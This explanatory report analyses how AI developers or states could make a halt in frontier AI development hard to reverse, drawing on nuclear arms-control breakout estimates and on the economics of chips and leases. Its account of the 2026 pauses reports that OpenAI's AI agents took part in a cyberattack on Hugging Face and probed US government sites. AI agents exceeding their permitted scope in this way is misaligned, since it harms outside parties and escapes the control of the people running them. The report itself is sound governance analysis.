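# How a developer or nation could make its restraint on AI hard to reverse

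## What does it take to resume AI development after a halt?

Restraint in AI development is a decision by a developer or state to stop or slow work on more capable AI. It is usually easy to reverse because the developer or state keeps its computer chips, trained models, staff and know-how. Researchers in AI governance have therefore looked for measures that would make restarting take longer. A developer or state could sell or scrap its training chips, place them in an outsider's custody, delete its trained models, bind itself by law, or dissolve its research teams. States have done comparable things with weapons, cutting them up and destroying them while inspectors watched. For AI, most of these measures have only been proposed. How much time any of them could add depends on which of the things needed to build a model the developer would have to replace.

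### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing nodes, in which numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between nodes. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples until the network performs well. The trained weights are stored in a file that can be copied like any other, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

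The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives it broad knowledge. Post-training refines the model with less computation and more human labour. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the training software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the weights from which training can continue, so that if training is interrupted, the developer loses only the work done since the last save. Running the finished model for users, called inference, is a separate activity but can use the same chips.

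Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, for years the standard training chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a third of that speed, 100,000 H100s would take a little under six months to complete a training run of Grok 4's size, and 50,000 would take almost a year.

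The final training run of a released model accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. What a developer learns from this work is held in its code and records, and in its staff's tacit knowledge, the know-how gained through practice that written records do not fully capture. As long as the developer keeps that knowledge, it does not have to pay for the same work again when it resumes after a halt.

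Resuming AI development after a halt takes chips, the buildings and electric power to run them, data, code, model weights and checkpoints, skilled staff, money, and legal permission to use all of these.

### What survives an ordinary pause

The pauses of 2026 left nearly everything needed to resume development in place. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents were involved in a cyberattack on the startup Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company reviewed its research workloads one at a time and restarted those that met new security rules. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, and many other workloads were waiting for engineers to move them into more secure environments. The restart took time, but the remaining work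 was engineering that OpenAI had required of itself, and the company had its chips, weights and staff available throughout.

OpenAI paused training again in September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected further pauses later. Anthropic, its main American rival, delayed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Each company decides for itself when to proceed.

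A pause can leave an actor able to move faster than before. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab whose computing capacity keeps growing while it waits, so it makes up part of the lost time afterwards. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that freeze frontier development, one of them six months behind the other, but keep installing chips, with compute doubling every six months. If the country behind secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it restarts after two years, it needs 5.74 months. These illustrative figures assume that chip purchases continue at full speed during the halt, though buyers who could no longer train larger models might well order fewer. Still, a halt that leaves chip purchases alone tends to become easier to end quickly the longer it lasts.

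### The parts of resumption time

Resumption time is how long an actor would take to reach a stated level of AI capability after deciding to end its restraint. Arms controllers use a similar measure, breakout time, for how long a state would need to complete a prohibited activity once it decides to. Barnett and Scher (2025) apply that idea to AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They ask how to lengthen breakout time, for instance by dismantling the supply chain for AI chips, and how long it would need to be, but they leave both questions open.

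In its simplest form, resumption time is a sum:

*resumption time = time to decide and to lift legal bars + time to restore the slowest missing input + length of the training run*

To resume development, a developer or nation first has to reverse the halt, which may take a board vote, a court case or the repeal of a statute. It then has to restore inputs such as chips, engineers and electricity. It can recruit engineers and negotiate for electricity while it waits for chips, so this step takes only as long as the slowest input.

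Removing an input may not delay a restart at all if another input takes longer to replace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would need twelve months to obtain new chips and five to rebuild its research team. A measure that raised the rebuilding time to eight months would not delay the restart, because the new team would still be waiting for chips. But if a cloud company could rent the developer enough chips within a month, the team would be the slowest input, and the same measure would add the full three months. Nobody can be sure in advance which of these situations will hold years later. The best argument for acting on an input that does not look like the slowest is therefore that it insures against having misjudged the others.

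The sum simplifies reality in several ways. Its parts overlap, because a company can order chips while a legislature is still debating. Training can also begin before the last chip arrives, and Epoch AI thinks new chips could be added in the middle of a run with some engineering effort. Deleted weights also don't fit the formula neatly. If no copy survives, the only way to get them back is to train again, so losing them lengthens the training run. An actor that still has a good checkpoint may be able to skip most of pre-training.

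Training runs also have a practical maximum length, because methods and chips keep improving and past some point a developer does better to start later with better tools. Epoch AI puts that point at about nine months, with a range of roughly six to fourteen. A developer left with very few chips would therefore normally wait or look for more chips rather than train for three years, so the loss of chips would mainly add to restoration time. This estimate assumes that progress continues at its historical rate. In a worldwide halt, methods and chips would presumably improve more slowly, so developers would gain less by waiting, and very long runs on few chips would make more sense.

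### Regaining one's old level and catching up with rivals

The definition refers to a stated level of capability, and what it takes to resume can be completely different depending on the level chosen. An actor may want to regain the capability it had when it stopped, or to catch up with rivals that continued development.

Algorithmic progress reduces the training compute a developer needs to match the level at which it halted. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, with a range of two to six. Meanwhile, rivals that did not halt move further ahead. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

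For illustration, suppose a developer gives up eight ninths of its chips and returns after two years. Suppose also that both trends hold and that it can learn the improved methods. Reaching its old level would now take a ninth of the original compute, so its remaining chips could do it in a training run as long as the original. But it would be far behind its rivals, whose newest models would have used 25 times the compute of the developer's last model, or 225 times what its remaining chips can deliver in the same period.

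Latecomers can learn from leading developers through publications and rumour, and through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models for this purpose. If followers can skip much of the costly search for methods that work, a larger share of their research computing should go into final training runs. MiniMax's share was 22.6 percent, compared with OpenAI's 9.6 percent, which fits this prediction, but the share for Z.ai, another Chinese follower, was only 12.3 percent. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to settle the matter.

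Borrowing also has a limit. Distillation needs a stronger teacher, so it cannot by itself take anyone past the frontier, and if everyone observed the halt, there would be no stronger teacher to learn from. Borrowing is also limited in Gan's model. The follower initially gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's knowledge, but it gets less as the gap closes, which is why a six-month lag takes twelve months to close even when the leader stands still.

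For a single company in a competitive market, the distance to its rivals probably matters most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Amodei, 2026). For a government worried about a particular dangerous capability, the absolute level of AI capability matters more, whoever reaches it. So a measure that would ruin a company's competitive position may hardly delay the capability that worries the government.

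### Removing a capacity and penalising its use

Some measures remove the means to resume. A developer that has scrapped its chips, for example, cannot immediately train a model. Other measures leave the means in place but penalise their use, such as through a fine, a damages claim or the loss of a licence. The developer can then resume at once if it is willing to accept the penalty.

A penalty works only while it outweighs the gain from resuming. That gain may grow as rivals advance, and new owners or a new government may value it differently. Deterrence can also fall far short of prevention. With the payoffs chosen in Gan's calculations, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough to make cheating no more attractive than compliance, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

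Removing a capacity needed for AI development slows a restart regardless of anyone's motives at the time. But it delays a restart that everyone would welcome, such as one after a breakthrough in safety research, just as much as a reckless one. Legal measures can both discourage and slow a restart to some degree, because a statute that threatens a fine may also take months to repeal.

As of late 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI have said that AI development needs to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and six American companies have signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls. But the accord is only "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The pledges made so far carry no penalty for a company that speeds up again.

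*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a stronger proposal drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt dangerous training worldwide by controlling chips. In Plan A, another stronger proposal, written as a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China count each other's chips and confine training to audited data centres. The closest example to dissolving a team is at Anthropic, which is moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and other projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

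| Measure | What it removes or binds | Who could restore it | Has anyone done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling or scrapping training chips | Computing capacity | The former owner, by buying or renting chips | No public case as a measure of restraint |
| Placing chips in outside custody | Control over the chips or their use | The custodian; the owner, by seizing them | Proposed only; Plan A comes close |
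| Deleting model weights | The trained model and its checkpoints | Anyone with a copy; the developer, by training again | No public case as a measure of restraint |
| Binding the company or state by law | Permission to resume | Legislatures, courts, or the parties to the contract or treaty | Pledges without penalties; no statute or treaty halts frontier training |
| Dissolving research teams | Staff and tacit knowledge | The employer, by rehiring or retraining people | Not at a frontier developer; Anthropic's transfer leaves the staff in the company |

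A developer or nation that has sold its chips, deleted its model weights or dismissed its researchers can replace them without anyone's permission if it has money, time and willing sellers. If it has placed assets in another party's custody or is bound by law, then at least on paper someone else must agree or be overridden before it can resume.

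## How do arms controllers measure whether disarmament can be undone?

A state that gives up its nuclear weapons can usually build them again, because its scientists still know how and much of its industry remains. Arms controllers, who have dealt with this problem for some three decades, try to estimate how long rearming would take. In 2015, negotiators designed an agreement with Iran around such an estimate.

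### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

The idea that disarmament should be irreversible goes back to talks between Washington and Moscow in the 1990s, according to *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025). In 2000, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted the idea at their review conference as the fifth of 13 practical steps towards disarmament. The step is a single line that applies "the principle of irreversibility" to nuclear disarmament and related reductions without defining it. The principle was still underdeveloped 25 years later, according to *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament 2025* (Wilton Park, 2025), which announced the fourth meeting on the subject at Wilton Park, a British conference centre.

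*Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), a study for the London verification centre VERTIC, proposes measuring irreversibility on a scale of how difficult and expensive it would be for a state to rearm. Later researchers have built on this definition. The study uses a scale because no disarmament is irreversible in the dictionary sense of being impossible to undo. A state with the materials, the industry and the knowledge can rearm if it is determined enough. A state that has taken its warheads apart but kept the parts and the factories is at the low end of the scale. At the high end, a state has also destroyed the warheads' nuclear components, disposed of all its weapons-usable material, and closed or converted the plants that made the material and the bombs. Rearming from there would be slow and expensive, and other states would very probably notice.

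The order of the steps also affects how easily disarmament can be undone. Cliff and colleagues imagine a state that dismantles its last warhead and changes its mind a year later. If it had left its enrichment plants and stocks of nuclear material until the end, most of them would still be there, because eliminating them takes years. Cliff and colleagues therefore recommend starting to eliminate them early, before disarmament is complete. Past practice fell well short of this. When they wrote, no treaty had required the United States or Russia to dismantle any warheads, and the disabling of North Korea's Yongbyon site was meant to delay a restart by only about a year.

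Arms controllers also distinguish irreversibility from verification, which diplomats tend to mention together. Inspectors confirmed in the early 1990s that South Africa had destroyed its small nuclear arsenal. Their findings reassured other governments but could not have stopped South Africa from building new bombs. Inspection deters rearmament only if a state expects to be penalized when inspectors catch it.

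*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023), part of a project led by King's College London, defines irreversibility by both a state's capacity to rearm and its intent to do so. It also describes a weapons complex as falling apart unless governments constantly work to fund it, train recruits, refurbish equipment and keep politicians interested. When they stop, the links between equipment, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about the weapons' purpose begin to break down, and rebuilding them gets harder with time.

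This is encouraging for anyone who wants a halt to last, but it applies less well to AI, which has an enormous civilian industry. Ritchie notes that a country with civil nuclear power or naval reactors can reverse disarmament more easily than one without them, since much of the equipment and skill stays in use. Similarly, an AI developer that let its own research capacity decay could rebuild it by hiring staff and buying chips, because others would have kept those markets going.

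Ritchie also discusses a distinction between "total" irreversibility, which nobody can achieve, and "adequate" irreversibility. How much is adequate depends largely on how long other states need to notice a reversal and respond. Arms controllers can compare that period with breakout time, the time a state would need to rearm.

### How the Iran deal arrived at one year

Iran and six world powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in 2015. When the talks began, Iran could have produced the material for a bomb within weeks, and American negotiators had instructions to lengthen that time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

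The material is uranium rich in the isotope U-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent U-235, and a bomb normally needs uranium with more than 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas fast enough to separate the lighter U-235 from the heavier isotope. Engineers measure this work in separative work units, or SWU. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, estimates that enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU, and that Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, produces 0.75 to 1 SWU a year.

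Under the deal Iran could keep 6,104 IR-1s installed and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them, as Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* records. If Iran had no enriched uranium to start with, the sum would be:

*yearly output = 5,060 × 0.75 to 1 = about 3,800 to 5,060 SWU*

*time for one bomb = 5,000 ÷ yearly output = 12 to 16 months*

But Iran could also keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to about 3.5 percent, and so would have done part of the work in advance. The standard formula for separative work shows how much:

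*work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))*

P, W and F are the masses of enriched product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of U-235 in each. About 200 of the stockpile's 300 kilograms are uranium, and the rest is fluorine. If the waste contains 0.35 percent U-235, a typical value, making that stockpile takes about 800 SWU. Iran's permitted machines could then do the remaining 4,200 SWU or so in 10 to 13 months. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* gives the American government's figure for the same machines and stockpile as 12 months.

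The cap on the stockpile lengthened the time Iran would need to make a bomb. Shortly before the deal took effect, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for about seven warheads after further enrichment, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*. Most of the enrichment work for a bomb goes into the first few percent. With plenty of 3.5 percent uranium, Iran would have needed only about 1,500 SWU more for its first bomb, which the same 5,060 centrifuges could have done in four or five months. Cutting the number of centrifuges without removing the uranium would have left the negotiators far short of their goal of a year.

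Limits on centrifuges and on enriched uranium can partly substitute for each other, so negotiators can loosen one if they tighten the other. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated that, with its stockpile fixed at 300 kilograms, Iran would have needed about 13 times the permitted enrichment capacity to break out in four weeks.

The one-year figure covers only producing the nuclear material, and building a working weapon would take longer. The figure also assumes that Iran would use every machine and all the material it had declared, in plants that inspectors visited. Defense One points out that working only in secret sites would have taken much longer unless Iran had a hidden stock of centrifuges. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), published during the talks, criticized Washington for not demanding inspections intrusive enough to rule out such a stock.

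Breakout estimates vary with their assumptions, even among people who accept the method, and often describe the worst case, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to expand enrichment in later years. In August 2015, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, expected this to cut breakout time to six months by the deal's thirteenth year. A year later, after seeing Iran's confidential enrichment plan, the Institute (2016) lowered its estimate to four months.

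### Which steps were hard to undo

Some of the steps Iran took under the deal were hard to reverse. It removed the core vessel from its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons, and filled the vessel with concrete. Iran would have had to make or buy another vessel to complete the reactor as first designed. It also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. The centrifuges it was permitted to run would have taken nine months to a year to replace one tonne of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent.

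Other steps were much easier to reverse. Iran removed roughly two thirds of its centrifuges but stored them inside the country, monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It still owned them and had the staff to reinstall them. Inspectors could have reported it if Iran had taken them out of storage, but could not have stopped it. Much the same would be true of AI chips locked in a warehouse on their owner's land.

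The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran began to speed up its programme the following year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. By late February 2020 its breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6, according to Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*. Their estimate is not strictly comparable with the American government's, which uses a different method, but the drop is too large for the difference in method to explain. By June 2025 Iran could have made enough material for one bomb within days and for as many as ten within weeks.

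Better machines account for part of the change. Two of Iran's later centrifuge models each do 3 to 5 separative work units a year, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, so between 1,000 and 1,700 of them can match 5,000 IR-1s. A later calculation, *Coming Up Short*, finds that the 2015 limits would no longer restore a one-year breakout time. Even if Iran gave up all its enriched uranium and took down every centrifuge, its breakout time would be only six or seven months, provided it had machines on hand to install. Iran gave up the product of years of work when it sent its uranium abroad, but it could still redo that work in less time.

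In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. Since then outsiders have lacked the numbers to calculate a breakout time. The IAEA's last figure for uranium enriched to 60 percent was 440.9 kilograms, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. By the standard formula, that enrichment would take less than 100 separative work units (SWU) per bomb, which a few hundred old centrifuges could do in a few months. The breakout time now depends on whether the material is still accessible and whether Iran has any working centrifuges.

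The IAEA told its members in 2026 that it could give no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's uranium stockpile, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). The agency believes that Iran stored some of the uranium in tunnels at Isfahan, but it stopped all verification in the country after 28 February, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026). Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran told the agency that month that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while Iran was under threat of attack, according to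 Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

An estimate of breakout time is therefore only as reliable as the latest inspection. The destruction probably lengthened the time Iran would need to break out, but because inspectors have lost access, other governments can no longer say by how much, or count on noticing if Iran starts.

### Does the ability to rebuild deter cheating?

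All of this assumes that a longer breakout time is better. The American writer Jonathan Schell argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that disarmed states should deliberately stay able to rearm. Ford (2010) traces his argument in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*. Schell thought a state that broke an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons would gain little, because the states it threatened would quickly build their own: "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." He believed the lasting knowledge of how to make the bomb would keep abolition stable, though critics usually cite that knowledge as an objection to abolition.

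American officials had reasoned similarly in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own all dangerous nuclear plants. Because no such authority could defend a plant against the country around it, the report suggested spreading the plants among the major powers, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others could do the same and none would gain an advantage.

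Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of deterrence, thought Schell's world would be dangerous. He argued in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009) that "having the bomb" is best understood as a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce by what date. At the first sign of a major war, every capable government would have to assume that the others were starting to build, and would start too. Whoever finished first would have a strong reason to bomb its rivals' facilities or demand surrender before they caught up. Governments would therefore keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and practise them.

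The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whom Ford cites, rejected Schell's idea because he held that only actual weapons can deter, not the factories that make them. Cliff and colleagues cite a warning by the American National Academy of Sciences that permitted weapons work would provide cover for secret weapons work. But the academy also saw an advantage in Schell's idea, because a state that may keep the capacity to rebuild has less reason to hide a few bombs as insurance. Michael Mazarr, who edited a book on such "virtual" arsenals, doubted that any government would plan to fire its weapons as fast as it assembled them. Ford sees little reason to share Mazarr's confidence unless the slower side's facilities could survive an attack.

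An example with invented numbers suggests that the two views are less opposed than they look. Two states each need 12 months to build a bomb. One starts in secret, and the other notices after three months and starts too, so the cheater has a bomb three months before its rival. If both needed 24 months, the cheater's lead would still be three months, but the two governments would have 21 months instead of nine to settle the matter after the discovery. Schell's deterrent would be as strong as before, and Schelling's race would be slower. If only the honest state needed 24 months, however, the cheater's lead would grow to 15 months.

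Slow rearmament is much safer when it applies to everyone, and a cheater's lead depends above all on how soon others detect the cheating. Schelling was pessimistic about detection, pointing out that the plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer. For AI, the same reasoning favours measures that rivals adopt together. A developer that scraps its chips while its rivals keep theirs loses its ability to respond to them, and may give them less reason to hold back.

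New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* raises a more basic objection. It questions whether irreversibility is desirable, since states do not acquire nuclear weapons by accident. A government may one day have a good reason to rearm, just as a developer may have a good reason to resume.

### A breakout time for an AI pause

In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, an essay published online proposed applying the method of the Iran deal to AI. The proposal would limit permitted models so that a skilled and well-funded team starting from the best of them would need at least two to three years to build dangerous ones, meaning models that can improve themselves without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The usual way to design a pause is to forbid models above some level of capability, rather than to work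 backwards from danger in this way.

The figure includes a large margin for error because governments and international bodies react slowly, and the aim is to be confident that they would have at least a year. If the true time were a third of the estimate, an estimate of three years would still leave a year to act, but an estimate of one year would leave four months, which might not be enough.

As with Iran, a stricter limit on one thing could make up for a looser limit on another. A pause that permitted a stronger model might have about the same breakout time as one that permitted a weaker model and twice as many chips. The limits would also tighten as circumstances changed. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could lower the permitted capability. If someone released an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) more capable than the limit allowed,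 the authority could reduce the number of chips each actor may hold.

The target looks very hard to meet given the current state of AI. The essay estimates that full self-improvement was only one to two years away at the current pace, so a freeze at the existing frontier would miss the target from the first day unless it came with deep cuts in chips. The essay therefore also calls for destroying some of the newest models.

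The most serious flaw in the comparison with uranium is that it leaves out feedback. AI models already help researchers build their successors, whereas enriched uranium does not help a centrifuge enrich more uranium. Suppose a team would need three years to reach the danger level at its starting pace, but AI assistance raises that pace by a constant percentage with each equal step of progress, until the team is working four times as fast at the end. It would finish in under 20 months, taking 13 months over the first half of the distance and six and a half over the second. A pause set close to the danger level would therefore leave much less time than the remaining distance suggests.

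Uranium enrichment also gets easier as it proceeds, since going from 3.5 to 90 percent takes less than a third of the total work. But inspectors can weigh the uranium, and physicists have a formula for the work that remains. Nobody has a comparable formula for AI, and the essay allows that an estimate might be wrong by a factor of three, which is far rougher than Albright and Burkhard's range for Iran. Scarce chips would, however, limit how much AI can speed up AI research. AI systems doing research, like human researchers, have to test their ideas in experiments, which use most of a developer's research computing. Limits on chips would therefore be more valuable in a pause than a count of training runs would suggest.

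AI may be easier to control than uranium in one respect. Several countries can supply most centrifuge parts, but only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it builds only about 60 a year. Outsiders could watch ASML for signs of new capacity. Existing capacity would be harder to control. Iran had no bomb when it signed, while AI developers already own models that they can copy and very large numbers of chips.

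Better methods would also shorten an AI breakout time much faster than better centrifuges shortened Iran's. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year. If that continues, a capability that would take three years to develop on a fixed set of chips would take only one year on the same chips twelve months later. The schedule negotiated with Iran allowed a threefold drop in breakout time over 13 years. A ban on research into more efficient methods, which the essay expects any serious pause to include, would slow the decline but probably not end it.

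To hold the target, the authority would have to keep taking chips or models away from actors that had obeyed the rules. Iran could expect looser limits after ten years of compliance, but participants in this kind of AI pause would face tighter ones, perhaps every year. The essay does not explain what would persuade them to stay.

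## What does a developer or state gain by selling or scrapping training chips?

A developer that sells or scraps its training chips cannot train a frontier model until it buys or rents replacements, so the delay depends on how quickly it can get them. In late 2026 new chips are scarce, but a large developer can sometimes rent a lot of capacity within weeks.

### Who can use the capacity afterwards

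A developer can sell its chips, destroy them, convert them to inference, end its leases on other companies' chips, or cancel its orders for future chips and power.

Selling moves the chips to another user, who may well be a rival, because the buyers able to pay for tens of thousands of chips at once are mostly other AI developers and the cloud companies that supply them. Renting can have the same result. In May 2026, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent out capacity at both of its Colossus data centres to Anthropic, a direct competitor, while training its own next model at the newer site, Colossus 2. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the only user of Colossus 1.

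Selling training chips to many small buyers would slow the seller without strengthening one rival, but it would also make the chips harder for governments to find if they later wanted a general halt. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and warns that a wide spread of AI chips might be effectively irreversible. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a chip registry and location checks after each sale, which would reduce this problem.

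A developer or state that converts its training chips to inference still owns them. If it only schedules different work on the same cluster, it can return to training almost at once. Breaking up the cluster would slow that return. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inference chips can therefore sit in small groups in different places, without the fast network links that a large training run needs. The owner would then have to move hardware or rebuild networks before training again.

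Some development can still continue on inference chips, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into running the model to produce outputs for scoring. Barnett also points out that models able to automate AI research could improve training methods through inference alone. The owner would also need customers for the new capacity. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If Anthropic turned the rest over to inference, it would more than triple its serving capacity.

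Many developers own few chips to sell. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). OpenAI trains largely in data centres owned by Microsoft and Oracle, while Google and Meta own most of theirs. When a tenant ends its lease, the landlord can use the chips or rent them to someone else. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with computing and also develop competing models.

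Sometimes a group of lenders finances the chips a developer leases. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported $36 billion deal in which a company set up for the purpose would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic gave up those chips, the lenders would presumably want them leased to someone else as soon as possible.

Cancelling a chip order doesn't reduce a developer's present capacity, but it stops the build-up of chips that can make a long halt easier to end. The cancelled chips go to the next customer in the queue, and cancelling a power contract likewise frees electricity for another data centre.

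| Act | Who holds the capacity afterwards | Effect on the world's stock of chips | What the developer needs to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling chips | The buyer, possibly a rival | None | New or rented chips |
| Destroying chips | Nobody | Falls | New or rented chips |
| Converting to inference | The same owner | None | A change of schedule, or a rebuilt cluster |
| Ending leases | The landlord or its next tenant | None | A new lease |
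| Cancelling orders and power contracts | The next customer in the queue | None, unless makers cut production | A new place in the queue |

### What losing 90 percent of the chips does to a training run

The length of a training run follows from a simple formula:

*training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)*

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a developer achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the compute of Grok 4, on 100,000 H100s that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40 percent utilisation:

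*10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days*

If the developer gives up 90 percent of its chips, the same run takes about 2,900 days, or nearly eight years. At the current pace of progress, the longest run that makes sense is roughly nine months. In that time, the remaining 10,000 chips could deliver about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little under a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

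Now suppose the developer rents 90,000 H100s from a cloud company. The run again takes 290 days, so selling or scrapping its own chips has delayed the developer only by the time needed to sign a contract and set up the rented ones. If that takes two months, the developer finishes after about 350 days instead of 290.

The remaining tenth of the chips is still enough for a large training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 10,000 remaining H100s could exceed that limit in under three days. The draft would therefore also forbid keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit.

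### How quickly a developer can rent or buy capacity

A developer or state that has sold or scrapped its training chips can regain computing capacity fastest by renting. Anthropic and SpaceX signed the Colossus deal in May 2026, and the capacity was to ramp up during May and June, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 alone has computing capacity equivalent to about 280,000 H100 chips. Anthropic thus arranged to add nearly three times the capacity of the cluster in the example within about two months.

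It could do so because SpaceXAI had capacity to spare, and a developer returning from a halt might find no company that did. It would also depend on that company's willingness to keep renting to it, since either side can end the Colossus agreements on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that notice on one of the two agreements could first be given in January 2027 and take effect by early April.

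Renting computing at short notice is expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes Anthropic as saying that computing bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. Under the May agreements, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If that payment covered only Colossus 1, the price would be about $4,500 a month for each H100 equivalent, so the true price is lower. At $4,500, renting 90,000 H100s for the 290-day run would cost about $3.8 billion.

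A large, well-funded developer could probably afford to rent chips from cloud companies. Scrapping its own chips therefore adds little to the time it would need to resume training, unless those companies refuse to rent to it or a law forbids them to.

Buying chips takes longer, mainly because memory is scarce. Training chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed next to the processor to feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, one of its few makers, expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Customers have requested more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory as the company can supply (Nexithon Technologies, *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029*, 2026). Long-term contracts with 14 customers cover more than half of planned production in 2027 and 2028, and deals under negotiation would take up the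 rest through 2029.

A new buyer might not have to wait until 2030. Chip designers such as Nvidia have their own memory supply, and a developer with enough money can outbid others for finished chips. The wait can also change quickly. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that the wait for an Nvidia H100 fell from as much as 11 months in late 2023 to three or four months in early 2024.

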